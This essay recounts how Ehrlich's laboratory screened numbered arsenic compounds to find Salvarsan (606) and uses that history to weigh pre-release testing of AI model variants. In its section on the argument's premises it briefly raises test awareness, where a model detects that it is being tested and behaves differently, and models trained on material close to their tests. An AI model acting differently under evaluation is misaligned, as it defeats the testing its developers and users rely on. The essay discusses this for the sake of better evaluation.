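# Ehrlich's Screening of Numbered Arsenic Compounds as a Precedent for Testing AI Model Variants Before Release

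## Ehrlich's search, AI model variants and the argument from precedent

Between 1906 and 1910 the German physician Paul Ehrlich and his staff in Frankfurt made hundreds of arsenic compounds, tested them on infected animals and chose one, number 606, as a treatment for syphilis. The Hoechst company sold the compound, arsphenamine, as Salvarsan. According to Christensen's *Drugs That Changed Society* (2021), it was the first marketed drug to cure a bacterial disease. AI developers now follow a superficially similar process, in which they make many versions of a model, test them and release one.

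The argument from precedent is that making many candidates, testing them and keeping the best once produced a drug that worked, so the same procedure should give good grounds for releasing an AI model. This holds only if AI models resemble arsenic compounds in the respects that made the procedure work, which is much less obvious than the outward similarity. The argument doesn't depend on AI developers having copied Ehrlich, and there is no evidence that they did.

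### Syphilis and arsenic before 1906

Syphilis was common in Europe in Ehrlich's day. *Treatment rates for the pox in early modern England* reproduces the historian Simon Szreter's estimate that 7.77% of men in their mid-thirties in England and Wales had caught it by 1911–12, with rates of 4.60% in rural districts and 11.37% in London. Christensen gives a rougher estimate of one Londoner in ten and one Parisian in six. Deaths from other infections were falling fast. In Denmark, infectious disease accounted for 72% of all deaths in the late 1870s and 42% at the start of the twentieth century, while syphilis's share stayed at about 0.2%.

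The standard drug was mercury. The usual course, according to *Some Points on the Modern Treatment of Syphilis* (1909), an article in the British journal *The Hospital*, was a daily mercury pill for about two years. The pills caused colic, diarrhoea and an inflamed mouth. Many patients stopped taking them, saw no immediate harm, and gave up treatment while still uncured. Some doctors instead had patients rub mercury ointment into their skin for twenty minutes a day, or injected a mercury salt about once a week. The injections were more reliable but could be very painful.

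In 1905 the German researchers Fritz Schaudinn and Erich Hoffmann found a thin, corkscrew-shaped microbe in syphilitic sores. According to *The Etiology of Syphilis* (1905), a report from that June, Schaudinn's group had found the microbe in all 26 sores and patches they examined, and two scientists at the Pasteur Institute in Paris had found it in four of six infected apes. Nobody could yet grow it in the laboratory, so some doubt remained. By 1908 most doctors accepted it as the cause, according to *Fritz Schaudinn* (1908). The American physician Samuels explained in *Ehrlich's "606"* (1911) that once researchers knew the microbe and could pass the disease to animals, they could try drugs against it in rabbits.

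Ehrlich's interest in arsenic came from work on a different disease, sleeping sickness, which is caused by single-celled parasites called trypanosomes. Steverding (2010), in *The development of drugs for treatment of sleeping sickness*, describes how doctors came to treat it with an arsenic compound called atoxyl. The French scientist Antoine Béchamp had made atoxyl in 1859. Its name means "non-toxic", and it was reputed to be 40 to 50 times less poisonous than arsenic acid. Around 1904 the Canadian doctor Harold Wolferstan Thomas reported that it worked in infected animals. The bacteriologist Robert Koch then gave it to patients in East Africa, and about 2% of them went blind. *Sleeping Sickness Epidemics and Colonial Responses in East and Central Africa, 1900–1940* puts the figure at up to 20%, perhaps because that count includes partial blindness. Koch asked Ehrlich for derivatives of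 atoxyl that would be safer and work better.

Doctors also had reason to think that a drug for trypanosomes might work on syphilis, because they placed the two microbes in the same group. The James Lind Library's *Paul Ehrlich and studies of the effects of dyes on infectious organisms* repeats this mistaken grouping. Trypanosomes are protozoa, whose cells have a nucleus. The syphilis microbe is a bacterium and appears in *Notification that new names of prokaryotes, new combinations and new taxonomic opinions*, a 2026 list of names for organisms without a nucleus.

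Ehrlich wanted a chemical that would kill the parasite and spare the patient. He called the search chemotherapy, and his definition of it, which *The Discovery of Penicillin* reproduces, is a plan of work: start from a substance that shows some activity, make derivatives of it, and try each one. In lectures for a London audience, published in *Experimental Researches on Specific Therapeutics*, Ehrlich (1908) warned that with so many chemicals available, finding the right ones would take "a large amount of empirical work". In the same lectures he used the phrase "charmed bullets", a forerunner of the "magic bullet" now associated with his drugs, to describe antitoxins and other protective substances that the body makes. The chemist had to get as close to that ideal as trial and error allowed. In *Partial cell functions*, his Nobel lecture of December 1908, Ehrlich (1908) spoke of a complete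 cure with one injection, a very ambitious goal when treatment with mercury pills could last two years.

All of these compounds were more or less poisonous to both parasite and patient. Samuels stated the resulting rule that a useful drug must not poison the patient at the dose that kills the parasite. The *dose ratio* measures how well a drug meets this rule. It is the *curative dose*, the smallest that clears the infection in the test animal, divided by the *tolerated dose*, the largest that the animal survives without serious harm. If the curative dose is 2 milligrams and the tolerated dose is 10, the ratio is 0.2. A smaller ratio is better. Atoxyl's ratio in patients was close to 1, so the dose needed to cure a patient was nearly the largest the patient could tolerate.

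A *screen* is a quick, uniform test that researchers apply to many *candidates* to decide which go further. It is nearly always a *stand-in test*, meaning that researchers predict how a candidate will perform in real use from how it performs elsewhere, such as in an infected rabbit. A screen can throw out a good candidate (a *false rejection*) or let through a harmful or useless one (a *false pass*). Ehrlich's own "therapeutic sieve" had the narrower purpose of showing whether a substance was a new type of drug, and it did not test whether the substance was safe to give to a person. His laboratory bred trypanosomes that resisted all three known types of drug against them, so any new substance that killed these parasites had to belong to a fourth type.

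### Model variants, checkpoints and testing before release

An AI language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts those numbers in small steps, often over weeks or months. Engineers save copies along the way, partly in case training crashes, and each saved copy is called a *checkpoint* (or snapshot). A checkpoint is a working model that the engineers can run, test or train further.

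One training effort can yield many models. After the long first stage, which usually costs the most, a developer can take one checkpoint and fine-tune it several times with different material. Fine-tuning is further, cheaper training on sample answers or on ratings of the model's own answers. Even when the weights stay fixed, behaviour changes with the settings, such as the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A *model variant* is any version that the developer could release. Three checkpoints, four sets of fine-tuning data and two sets of standing instructions already make 24 variants.

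So far this is quite close to Ehrlich's plan of starting with something active and making derivatives, but the objects are very different. A chemist can draw the difference between two derivatives of atoxyl, which may be one small group of atoms. Model variants can differ in billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably work out from those numbers alone how differently the variants will behave.

However, Ehrlich drew some of his compounds' structures incorrectly. He thought that each molecule of arsenophenylglycine, his most promising compound before 606, was a pair of units with a double bond between their arsenic atoms. Steverding reports that later chemists found longer structures with single bonds. The mistake did little harm because Ehrlich judged compounds by their effects in animals. A large part of the precedent's appeal for AI is that a screen can pick out a good candidate that nobody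 fully understands.

Before the public can use an AI model, testers give each candidate the same written questions and tasks, score the results, and often try to coax it into harmful answers. Someone then decides which candidate to release, if any. The written prompts are a stand-in test, as the rabbit was, because they take the place of the people who will later use the model. A developer can also use *staged testing*, which spreads the decision over several steps. Each step exposes more people or more of the world to the model, and the developer decides between steps whether to stop or go on.

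### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument from Ehrlich's precedent runs as follows:

1. A stand-in test predicts what matters in use.
2. Choosing the best scorer among many candidates yields a better candidate.
3. Candidates do not behave differently because someone is testing them, and nobody has built them to pass the test.
4. The thing released is the thing tested.
5. Someone is able and willing to stop a release on the results.

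Therefore, screening and selecting gives good grounds for release.

"Good grounds" means only a reasonable basis for going ahead and does not rule out surprises. Even so, the argument needs all five premises, and none of them held automatically for arsenic compounds.

Premise 1 failed in part with arsenophenylglycine, because the animal tests did not reveal its danger to a few patients. In his Nobel lecture, Ehrlich called it "an entirely ideal remedy in animal experiments". Steverding reports that it was safe and effective in people except for a few patients, who had a severe and often fatal reaction.

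One problem with Premise 2 is that every test score contains some luck. If a hundred identical candidates take a noisy test, one of them still comes first. The best scorer therefore tends to owe part of its score to luck. This is called *selection bias*, and it matters most when the real differences between candidates are small. The differences between Ehrlich's compounds were sometimes enormous. Atoxyl did nothing to trypanosomes in a test tube, while one of its chemical relatives killed them within an hour at one part in a million, and another was stronger still. Luck can't explain a gap that large, but it could easily explain a gap of one or two points between two fine-tuned versions of the same model. The best model in a poor batch may also still be too dangerous to release.

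Premise 3 hardly needed stating for chemicals, because a compound cannot detect whether it is in a laboratory rabbit or a patient. In Ehrlich's experiments, only the parasites adapted. When his laboratory treated infected animals with too small a dose, the surviving parasites could become resistant, and one arsenic-resistant strain kept its resistance through about 380 transfers from mouse to mouse over two and a half years. With AI, the model being tested may itself adapt. It may have *test awareness*, an ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Its developer may also have trained it on material much like the test.

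Premise 4 was a practical worry with 606 because the powder becomes very poisonous on contact with air. Samuels noted that it came in vacuum tubes for this reason. An AI developer can also change a model after testing it, by rewriting its standing instructions, connecting it to new tools or updating it a month after release.

The history of atoxyl shows why the argument needs Premise 5, which is about people. Doctors treating syphilis stopped using atoxyl after several patients went completely blind. In Africa, although the danger was known there too, doctors kept using it long after better drugs existed because it was cheap, kept well in the tropics and was easy to inject.

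### What a precedent can support

Ehrlich's own search relied on arguments from resemblance. The supposed kinship between trypanosomes and the syphilis microbe was false, yet it suggested an experiment worth doing. Christensen similarly calls Ehrlich's older idea, that dyes which stain particular microbes could also be used to attack them, a "wrong but fruitful working hypothesis". In both cases the proof came from tests on rabbits and then on patients, not from the resemblance. Anyone who had trusted the kinship would have discarded 606, since it turned out to be ineffective against trypanosomes. Ehrlich was wary of this kind of reasoning in others, and in the London lectures he complained of rivals who built "causal relationships on the ground of purely formal analogies".

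A precedent can suggest a procedure and show how that procedure can go wrong. I think the warnings matter at least as much as the suggestion, and they need less support. If an animal test once passed a drug that killed some patients, a stand-in test can pass a dangerous candidate, and anyone who relies on one should explain why theirs won't.

Ehrlich's success carries over less easily to language models. It shows that screening can work, but not that it works on them.

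A good argument from precedent requires identifying the feature that made the earlier case succeed, giving separate evidence that the new case shares it, and counting failures as well as successes. People remember Ehrlich's laboratory because of 606, so using it as the precedent already means choosing the most successful case. The overall record of such searches is decent but much less impressive than 606 alone. According to *The Discovery of Penicillin*, exhaustive searches for more drugs of this kind found so little that Salvarsan (606) and its derivative Neosalvarsan were the only chemotherapy for bacterial infections for 20 years. Other searches succeeded. Steverding reports that Bayer made and screened more than 1,000 related compounds before finding suramin, a sleeping-sickness drug, in 1917.

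Hardly any published writing seems to compare Ehrlich's screen with the testing of AI model variants. The closest is *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an undated essay on the modern drug industry by a physician with experience of clinical trials. The physician finds that early research and testing are much alike in the two fields, but that the later stages differ clearly. One difference bears directly on premise 1. Drug trials are designed to detect harm to the people who take the drug, not to find out whether someone could use it as a weapon against others. The physician concludes that AI developers will have to look elsewhere for guidance on that kind of risk.

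The essay also borrows a more specific rule from medicine for deciding how many trials are enough. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all attempts to misuse a model would succeed. The chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* reaches 3/*p*. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 well-funded groups could draw a dangerous capability out of a model, a developer would therefore need about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures. At roughly $1 million an attempt, the physician estimates the total cost at about $3 billion. This borrowing is safer than most because the arithmetic is the same for vaccines and language models. It still assumes that the hired groups try as hard and as cleverly as real attackers would.

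## How the laboratory numbered, tested and ranked its compounds

Ehrlich had little choice but to start with atoxyl. Raiziss, Schamberg and Kolmer explain in *Theoretical considerations bearing upon the chemotherapy of arsenical compounds* that it was the only organic (carbon-based) arsenic compound then known to act on trypanosomes, though it acted weakly. It was hard to improve because the structure chemists then accepted for the molecule left almost nowhere to change it.

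### Correcting the structure of atoxyl

Chemists made atoxyl by treating aniline with arsenic acid. Aniline is a ring of six carbon atoms with an amino group (one nitrogen atom and two hydrogens), which is the part that reacts readily. The makers of atoxyl believed that the arsenic had joined to this nitrogen. Ehrlich explained in his London lectures that this belief had stopped further work because, when acetic acid joins to aniline's nitrogen in the same way, the product hardly reacts with anything. If atoxyl had a similar structure, there was no point in trying to develop it.

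Alfred Bertheim, a chemist, took up the question soon after arriving in spring 1906 at the Georg Speyer Haus, Ehrlich's new research institute in Frankfurt. He and Ehrlich published the answer the following year, according to Travis in *Paul Ehrlich*. The amino group was free after all, and the arsenic was attached directly to the carbon ring, at the corner opposite the nitrogen. The new structure met some opposition, according to Lloyd, Morgan and colleagues (2005) in *Salvarsan*, but it was correct.

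Chemists now knew they could attach other groups to the nitrogen, or add new ones to the ring, while leaving the arsenic in place. Riethmiller (1999), in *Ehrlich, Bertheim, and atoxyl*, treats this knowledge as the beginning of chemotherapy, which seems fair, since nobody could have planned the later compounds without it.

One early derivative, acetyl-atoxyl, had an acetyl group, a fragment of acetic acid, attached to atoxyl's free nitrogen. It was far less poisonous to mice than atoxyl. Ehrlich's most virulent trypanosomes killed an untreated mouse within three days, yet acetyl-atoxyl saved two-thirds of the mice infected with them, even when the mice got it only 12 to 14 hours before they would have died. Ehrlich put its overall cure rate in mice at nearly 100%.

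### From pentavalent to trivalent arsenic

An atom's valency is the number of bonds it forms. Arsenic can form five (pentavalent) or three (trivalent), and in atoxyl it forms five.

Atoxyl's failure in the test tube was puzzling because it worked in infected animals. Travis suggests that Ehrlich may have remembered his early work on dyes, some of which lose their colour when living tissue chemically reduces them. If the body also reduced atoxyl, removing oxygen from the arsenic, then the compound that reached the parasite was different from the one injected. Ehrlich reduced atoxyl in the laboratory, making its arsenic trivalent, and the product killed trypanosomes in the test tube.

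Ehrlich proposed that trivalent arsenic, unlike pentavalent arsenic, has spare bonding capacity that lets it attach to a particular chemical group in the parasite, which he called a chemoreceptor. In practice, chemists no longer had to rely on the patient's body to convert the arsenic to its trivalent form. They could supply it in that form and vary the rest of the molecule.

The episode also shows the danger of relying on the cheapest test. A laboratory that screened only in test tubes would have rejected atoxyl, and with it the family of compounds that led to 606. Lloyd and colleagues note that chemists generally assume the active form of 606 is itself a product of mild oxidation after injection, though nobody has fully proved this. A whole animal carries out such conversions whether or not the experimenter knows about them, which is a strong reason to test in one.

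### Who made the compounds and who tested them

Ehrlich directed the work and supplied most of the theory. Bertheim did the chemistry inside the institute, while Ludwig Benda, a chemist at the nearby Cassella dye company, made atoxyl derivatives on a larger scale. Benda had worked with Ehrlich before. In 1903 he had made a cotton dye more soluble, producing trypan red, one of the first synthetic substances to suppress trypanosomes in animals. Other staff did the biological testing, including the Japanese bacteriologist Sahachiro Hata, who arrived around May 1909.

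The obvious weak point in this arrangement was the handover from one group to the next. Benda made a compound whose ring carried a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygens) and a hydroxyl group (one oxygen and one hydrogen) as well as the arsenic. He sent it to the Georg Speyer Haus, where nobody used it, because of an oversight rather than a failed test. Ehrlich and Bertheim, who did not know about the sample, later made the same compound themselves and reduced it. The reduction turned the nitro group into an amino group, made the arsenic trivalent, and linked the rings through their arsenic atoms, producing 606.

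### What the number 606 counts

Sources disagree about whether the number 606 shows how many preparations the laboratory had tested. The James Lind Library and Lloyd and colleagues treat it as a running count, which would make 606 the 606th preparation tested. Travis calls it the sixth compound in a series beginning at 600, though on this reading the first compound was presumably 601, since the sixth number counting from 600 is 605. Arsenophenylglycine (418), 606 and Neosalvarsan (914) appeared in numerical order, but they would have done so under either system, so their numbers don't settle the matter.

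The dates are slightly more helpful. In his London lectures, published in 1908, Ehrlich said he had already examined more than 600 substances in his work on trypanosomes. If the laboratory numbered them all in a single count, 606 should date from about then or earlier. That fits the James Lind Library's account, in which Bertheim made it in 1907. Travis dates the preparation to May 1909, which is hard to fit into a single count unless it was a fresh batch of an older compound. Lloyd and colleagues reproduce a page from Ehrlich's notebook, dated 7 September 1909, that gives a structure for 606. The laboratory must have first made the compound before then, because Travis dates the German patent to June.

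The popular account of 605 failures followed by a success is therefore unreliable. It is safe to say that Ehrlich had hundreds of drugs tested in animals, as reported by Wechselmann (1910), a Berlin physician who was among the first to give 606 to patients. But many of those drugs were never candidates for the same use. Some were dyes, and Ehrlich had tested many of them against sleeping sickness. How far luck could explain the selection of 606 depends on how many compounds Hata tried on rabbits with syphilis. Travis says only that he tried "numerous" arsenic compounds, and the number may have been much smaller than 606.

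### A guided search

In the London lectures, Ehrlich said that finding any substance that kills trypanosomes would always be a matter of "chance and experiment". Theory could then help in deciding which changes to the substance to try.

The corrected structure of atoxyl revealed a free amino group, so the chemists altered that group. Atoxyl's failure in the test tube suggested reduction, so they reduced it. Trypanosomes that had become resistant to atoxyl also resisted several compounds that looked quite different apart from their arsenic. Ehrlich concluded that the parasite's receptor bound to this element, so chemists should keep the arsenic and change the rest of the molecule.

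The theory was still limited. Raiziss and colleagues, writing in Philadelphia about ten years after Salvarsan went on sale, complained that making compounds only to test them would never take the subject beyond "mere empiricism". They wanted to know what each group of atoms contributed. In their own experiments, adding two more amino groups to arsphenamine made it more poisonous and no better at curing. Attaching fatty-acid fragments to the existing amino groups made it less poisonous and less effective. These rules are useful, but they came from the same process of making and testing compounds.

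The laboratory's goal also changed. It had built up much of its stock of arsenic compounds for use against sleeping sickness before it tested them against syphilis. Lloyd and colleagues simplify this history when they describe a search that started from atoxyl and looked specifically for activity against syphilis.

A developer who tests twenty checkpoints saved from one training run is choosing among candidates that happened to arise, none of them designed to correct a fault in the one before. Fine-tuning a model to remove a particular fault, then testing whether the fault has gone, is much closer to what Bertheim and Ehrlich did. Anyone citing that success should make clear which of these two practices they are defending.

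### What counted as a cure

The laboratory tested its compounds on mice infected with trypanosomes, fowls with fowl spirillosis and rabbits with syphilis. Fowl spirillosis is caused by a corkscrew-shaped microbe similar to the one that causes syphilis. *Die experimentelle Chemotherapie der Spirillosen* (Ehrlich and Hata, 1910) also covers relapsing fever and yaws, two human diseases caused by related microbes.

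Ehrlich counted a treatment as a cure only if it left no parasites alive. If a drug killed 98 of every 100, he explained, the patient would improve at once, but the two survivors would multiply and the disease would return. He also wanted to kill all the parasites with the first dose, to avoid breeding resistance.

Killing every parasite often took a dose close to the lethal one, a risk Ehrlich accepted in animal experiments but never in people. One solution was to find a better compound. Another was to combine several drugs that all attacked the parasite but strained different organs of the patient, so that no single organ took all the strain. Other researchers had already used trypan red and atoxyl together to cure infections that neither drug could cure alone.

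These combinations show that a screen that tests candidates one at a time will reject two drugs that would have worked as a pair. Testing every pair is rarely practical, because six hundred compounds make 179,700 pairs, even with only one dose of each.

### Working out the dose ratio

An experimenter finds the tolerated dose by giving increasing amounts of a compound to a series of animals, and finds the curative dose by doing the same with infected animals. Both doses are usually measured in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The dose ratio is the curative dose divided by the tolerated dose.

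A 1912 article in *Popular Science Monthly* (volume 81) gave 606 a ratio of curative dose to tolerated dose of 1/58 in fowl spirillosis and 1/7 in rabbit syphilis. If a fowl and a rabbit could each tolerate 58 milligrams, the fowl would need 1 milligram to clear its infection and the rabbit a little over 8.

Researchers now usually turn the fraction upside down, so that a higher number is better. Raiziss and colleagues already did this in their paper. The modern therapeutic index also tends to use typical doses instead of extreme ones, dividing the dose that harms half of the subjects by the dose that works in half of them. One unusually tough or delicate animal therefore affects the result less.

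The paper's figures show why the ratio of curative to tolerated dose is more useful than the curative dose alone. Arsphenamine (606) had a curative dose of 23 milligrams per kilogram and a tolerated dose of 100, a ratio of 0.23. Neoarsphenamine (Neosalvarsan) had a curative dose of 40 and a tolerated dose of 254, a ratio of 0.16. (The paper prints "0.254 milligrams", evidently a slip for grams.) Neoarsphenamine therefore ranks below arsphenamine on curative dose alone but above it on the ratio, where lower is better. The order by ratio stays the same if one counts only the arsenic in each drug, because this changes both of a drug's doses by about the same proportion.

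The table sets these figures beside later ones for sleeping-sickness drugs from *Sleeping Sickness Epidemics and Colonial Responses in East and Central Africa, 1900–1940*.

| Drug | Infection | Dose ratio (lower is better) | Inverted (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 606 | Fowl spirillosis | 1/58, or 0.017 | 58 |
| 606 | Rabbit syphilis | 1/7, or 0.14 | 7 |
| 606, Philadelphia figures | Experimental infection, animal not named | 0.23 | 4.3 |
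| Neoarsphenamine, Philadelphia figures | Experimental infection, animal not named | 0.16 | 6.4 |
| Atoxyl | Sleeping sickness in patients | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| Suramin | Sleeping sickness, early stage | 1/60 or lower | 60 or more |
| Tryparsamide | Sleeping sickness, late stage | 1/2 | 2 |

Atoxyl's poor figure did not surprise doctors at the time. The Swedish physician Moberg (1910), in *Några ord om behandlingen af syfilis med arsenik*, observed that the dose needed to cure syphilis had proved very close to the poisonous dose. The sevenfold difference between 606 and atoxyl in the table is not an exact measure of their relative safety, because one figure comes from rabbits with syphilis and the other from people with sleeping sickness.

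The ratios are also less precise than they look, because an experimenter can try only certain doses. Suppose each dose is double the one before. If 4 milligrams cures and 2 does not, the true curative dose lies between them. If the animals survive 16 milligrams but not 32, the true tolerated dose lies between those two. The measured ratio is 4/16, or 1/4, but the true ratio could be almost as low as 2/32, or 1/16. An experimenter using doses this far apart can easily distinguish 1/58 from a ratio close to 1, but not 1/7 from 1/5.

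### One compound, several ranks

The table gives two very different dose ratios for 606, and both are valid. The tolerated dose depends on the animal, and the curative dose depends on both the animal and the infection, so a ratio applies only to a compound in a particular animal with a particular infection. A laboratory comparing 606 with a hypothetical compound whose ratio was 1/20 in both fowls and rabbits would choose 606 if it tested on fowls and the other compound if it tested on rabbits. A laboratory testing against trypanosomes would not choose 606, which turned out to be ineffective against them.

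Ehrlich told his London audience that the best drug differed from one animal species to another, so researchers had to repeat the work for each host and each parasite. In mice, arsenic compounds were much better at attacking the trypanosome of human sleeping sickness than the strains that cause disease in animals. Fuchsin dyes showed the reverse pattern. Acetyl-atoxyl was impressive in mice, but it broke down in the bodies of horses and could not work nearly as well there. Ehrlich was still hopeful because there were only a limited number of kinds of animal and trypanosome to test.

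That hope depends on being able to list the conditions of use. Ehrlich could name the host and the parasite that mattered to him. This is harder for the developer of a general-purpose AI model, because users will bring tasks that nobody listed beforehand, and a variant that ranks first on one set of prompts may rank third on another.

A good ratio also doesn't guarantee that a drug will work at every stage of a disease. Suramin's ratio is far better than tryparsamide's, but suramin could not reverse sleeping sickness once the parasites had entered the brain. Tryparsamide worked in patients at that stage, yet anyone who ranked the two by ratio alone would discard it. Other faults don't affect the ratio. Trypan blue attacked trypanosomes in cattle, but it also turned the cattle blue, which Travis says hurt sales in butchers' shops.

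### Hata's rabbits

Syphilis was difficult to give to animals. In the London lectures, Ehrlich said that Albert Neisser, a leading syphilis researcher, had injected monkeys with large quantities of infectious material under the skin or into the abdomen. The monkeys neither caught the disease nor became immune. Apes developed typical sores wherever the skin was infected, but lower monkeys did so mainly when infected on the eyebrows or penis.

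An infection that often fails to take is very bad for testing drugs. If half of all inoculated animals stay healthy without treatment, three animals given a useless drug at inoculation will all stay healthy one time in eight.

Moberg cites work from 1907 in which Paul Uhlenhuth and colleagues in Berlin used rabbits infected with syphilis to study atoxyl, so Hata was not the first to use them. According to Travis, Hata brought considerable experience of inoculating animals with syphilis. That skill made it practical to put many compounds through the same test.

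The design of the test mattered too. Uhlenhuth's rabbit experiments measured prevention, where an infection that failed to take can look like a success for the drug. Hata treated animals that were already visibly ill. Wechselmann reported that 606 rapidly healed the rabbits' large sores, which were full of the microbe. The experimenter could confirm under the microscope that each rabbit was infected before treating it, and check afterwards whether the microbes had gone. Because sores can heal by themselves, the speed of recovery was an important part of the evidence.

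A healed sore also doesn't prove that the whole body is free of infection. Uhlenhuth checked for this in apes by trying to reinfect them after atoxyl treatment. Some caught the disease a second time, which he took as proof that the drug had removed the first infection rather than left it latent.

Hata found that a single injection of 606 cured fowl spirillosis, and by June 1909, about a month after he arrived, he had treated syphilis successfully in rabbits. Ehrlich announced the rabbit cures that November.

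Improving a test can yield as many additional good drugs as making more compounds. If a laboratory has *N* candidates, a fraction *g* of them are good, and the test detects a good one with probability *s*, the laboratory will find *N* × *g* × *s* good drugs on average. With 600 candidates, two of them good, and a test that detects half of the good ones, it will find one on average. It could double that by making another 600 compounds of the same quality, or by improving the test until it detects every good one. Improving the test needs no new chemistry and avoids the extra false passes that another 600 candidates would bring.

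When *s* is close to zero, making more candidates hardly helps, even if they are excellent. This was true of 606 while the laboratory judged compounds by their effect on trypanosomes. It would also have been true in syphilis if, as the James Lind Library reports, two earlier assistants had already tried 606 on the right kind of microbe and dismissed it as useless.

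## What the tests caught and missed, in animals and in patients

If the story of the two assistants who dismissed 606 is true, Ehrlich's laboratory overlooked its best drug for about two years after Bertheim made it in 1907. According to the James Lind Library, Ehrlich later had Hata repeat the assistants' tests on spirochaetes, the group of microbes that includes the cause of syphilis. Hata found 606 better than every other drug the laboratory had tested, and Ehrlich was furious that poor methods had caused the delay. The Library took this story from a 1948 article, written nearly forty years after the events.

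### Was 606 a false rejection?

Steverding also dates 606 to 1907, but mentions only its failure against trypanosomes. That result was correct, so on this account nobody made a mistake. If the laboratory first made 606 in May 1909, as Travis says, nobody rejected it, because Hata was curing rabbits with it a month later. In that case, the missed chance was Benda's unused sample, which needed one more chemical reaction to become 606. Lloyd and colleagues call the notebook page from September 1909 the first record of 606, but it doesn't help decide between these accounts, since the German patent is older.

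The two accounts that begin in 1907 can both be true, because the laboratory could have tried 606 on trypanosomes, correctly found it inactive, and then tested it carelessly on spirochaetes.

Each account suggests a different precaution. If the assistants used a bad method, someone else should have repeated the test with a better one. Suppose a test detects a good drug half the time. At least one of two independent tests will detect it three times out of four, but repeating the same faulty procedure adds nothing. If 606 failed only against trypanosomes, the laboratory was right to reject it for sleeping sickness, but the result was not evidence about syphilis. In that case, the laboratory should have kept its rejects and tried them again on each new disease. If the laboratory lost track of Benda's sample, a list of compounds received but not yet tested would have been enough.

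Re-examining old material would have helped in every case. Laboratories have little reason to do it, because people injured by a harmful drug that passes the screen tell their doctors, but nobody complains about missing a good drug they have never heard of. Retesting a sample of the rejects gives only a rough estimate of how many good compounds the screen has missed. If a laboratory retests 50 of its 600 rejects and finds nothing good, about 6% of the others could still be good, which is more than 30 compounds. An AI developer can't make even this rough estimate if it deletes its rejected checkpoints.

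### Atoxyl and arsacetin

Atoxyl cured infected animals but blinded some of the people who took it. An experimenter who checks only whether mice survive and whether their blood is free of parasites won't notice that a mouse sees badly. Moberg cites a report from 1905, a year before Koch's expedition to East Africa, of a patient who went blind after taking atoxyl for a skin disease. Doctors treating syphilis then gave much larger doses, and poisonings became more common, often with damage to the optic nerve. Syphilis also tended to return sooner after atoxyl than after mercury.

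Animal tests did show that something was wrong with arsacetin, the acetyl-atoxyl that had cured nearly all of Ehrlich's mice. Steverding reports that at the high doses needed for a cure, the animals began to run uncontrollably in circles. This pointed to damage to the vestibular nerve, which carries the sense of balance, and suggested that the drug might also harm sight.

Patients did suffer this kind of harm. According to *Dioxydiamidoarsenobenzol* (1911), an article on 606 in *The Hospital*, atoxyl and arsacetin were notorious for destroying the optic nerve, and arsacetin had also caused deafness by damaging nerves. The nerve fibres for balance and hearing run side by side to the brain, so the circling mice were a fairly accurate sign of what would happen in people.

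Arsacetin's dose ratio depends on whether the experimenter counts a mouse's running in circles as serious harm. If the tolerated dose is the largest dose the mouse survives, arsacetin looks excellent. If circling counts as serious harm, the tolerated dose falls below the curative dose and the ratio rises above 1, which is at least as bad as atoxyl's ratio in patients. An AI developer faces a similar choice when a model completes every task but behaves strangely while doing so.

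Many doctors moved from atoxyl to arsacetin, which seemed less poisonous and just as strong. By 1910, Moberg reports, the prevailing view was that doctors should reserve arsacetin for exceptional cases that neither mercury nor potassium iodide had helped.

### Arsenophenylglycine and Alt's 31 patients

No compound did better in animals than arsenophenylglycine, number 418. Ehrlich reported in his Nobel lecture that one injection could cure every animal species of every kind of trypanosome infection. It also cured infections with a strain that his laboratory had bred for years to resist atoxyl. But a few patients had severe and often fatal reactions. These were a kind of hypersensitivity, in which a dose that most people tolerate can kill.

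A dose ratio worked out on small groups of animals is nearly useless for finding such reactions. If one animal in 100 would react badly, a test on 20 has an 82% chance of showing no reaction. The reaction may also be peculiar to humans, and then testing more mice would not reveal it. Arsenophenylglycine may have disappointed as a treatment too. Steverding calls it effective in people, but the James Lind Library says it was less powerful than atoxyl in Africa.

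The psychiatrist Konrad Alt tried arsenophenylglycine for seven months on patients with progressive paralysis, a late form of syphilis that attacks the brain. He followed their progress with the Wassermann reaction, a blood test for syphilis (Alt, 1909, *Behandlungsversuche mit Arsenophenylglyzin bei Paralytikern*). All 31 patients had repeatedly tested positive before treatment. Seven became negative, but one of them turned positive again after five weeks. In a larger number, the reaction weakened considerably and then returned to its old level. Alt thought the low doses at the start might explain some of the failures.

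Many patients also seemed better, but Alt refused to draw a conclusion from so few cases of "so changeable a disease" and asked for a larger series and longer observation. His caution was wise, because patients with progressive paralysis sometimes improve for a while without treatment.

The passage the James Lind Library quotes from Alt's paper names arsenophenylglycine, so the Library is mistaken in presenting the paper as the first published report of Salvarsan's effects in patients. Alt reported on Salvarsan (606) the following year. The same mistake may explain why the Library dates the first use of Salvarsan in patients to spring 1909, before Hata had cured a rabbit of syphilis with it.

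Alt saw no disasters, but 31 patients are too few to be very reassuring. If a drug kills one patient in 100, the chance of seeing no deaths among 31 is about 73%. Even if it kills nine in 100, the chance is still about one in twenty. Alt's result was therefore compatible with the fatal reactions that other patients suffered.

### The first trials of 606

Koch had recently tested tuberculin, his supposed cure for tuberculosis, on patients without any system, and the result was a disaster. For 606, Ehrlich instead chose a small group of doctors in Uchtspringe, Magdeburg, Bonn, St Petersburg and Pavia, advised them on doses and on which patients to treat, and arranged for them to keep careful records.

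By the summer of 1910, the reports Moberg reviewed covered roughly 380 patients, not counting those with relapsing fever. Alt had treated about 150 at his mental hospital, Schreiber and Hoppe about 150, and Wechselmann about 80 in Berlin. Doctors in private practice couldn't yet get the drug, which Moberg thought fortunate.

The tests in rabbits had predicted the immediate effects very well. One adequate dose had cleared the microbes from rabbits' sores within 24 hours, and patients' sores were visibly shrinking in the same time. Small sores healed in a couple of days, and inflamed throats recovered in three or four. Between 84% and 92% of patients with a positive Wassermann reaction gradually became negative. Ehrlich's tests in mice had also predicted a problem, since the trypanosomes infecting them could become resistant to arsenic compounds. James McDonagh, a surgeon at a London hospital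 for venereal diseases, later described patients who responded poorly to Salvarsan after earlier treatment with other arsenic drugs.

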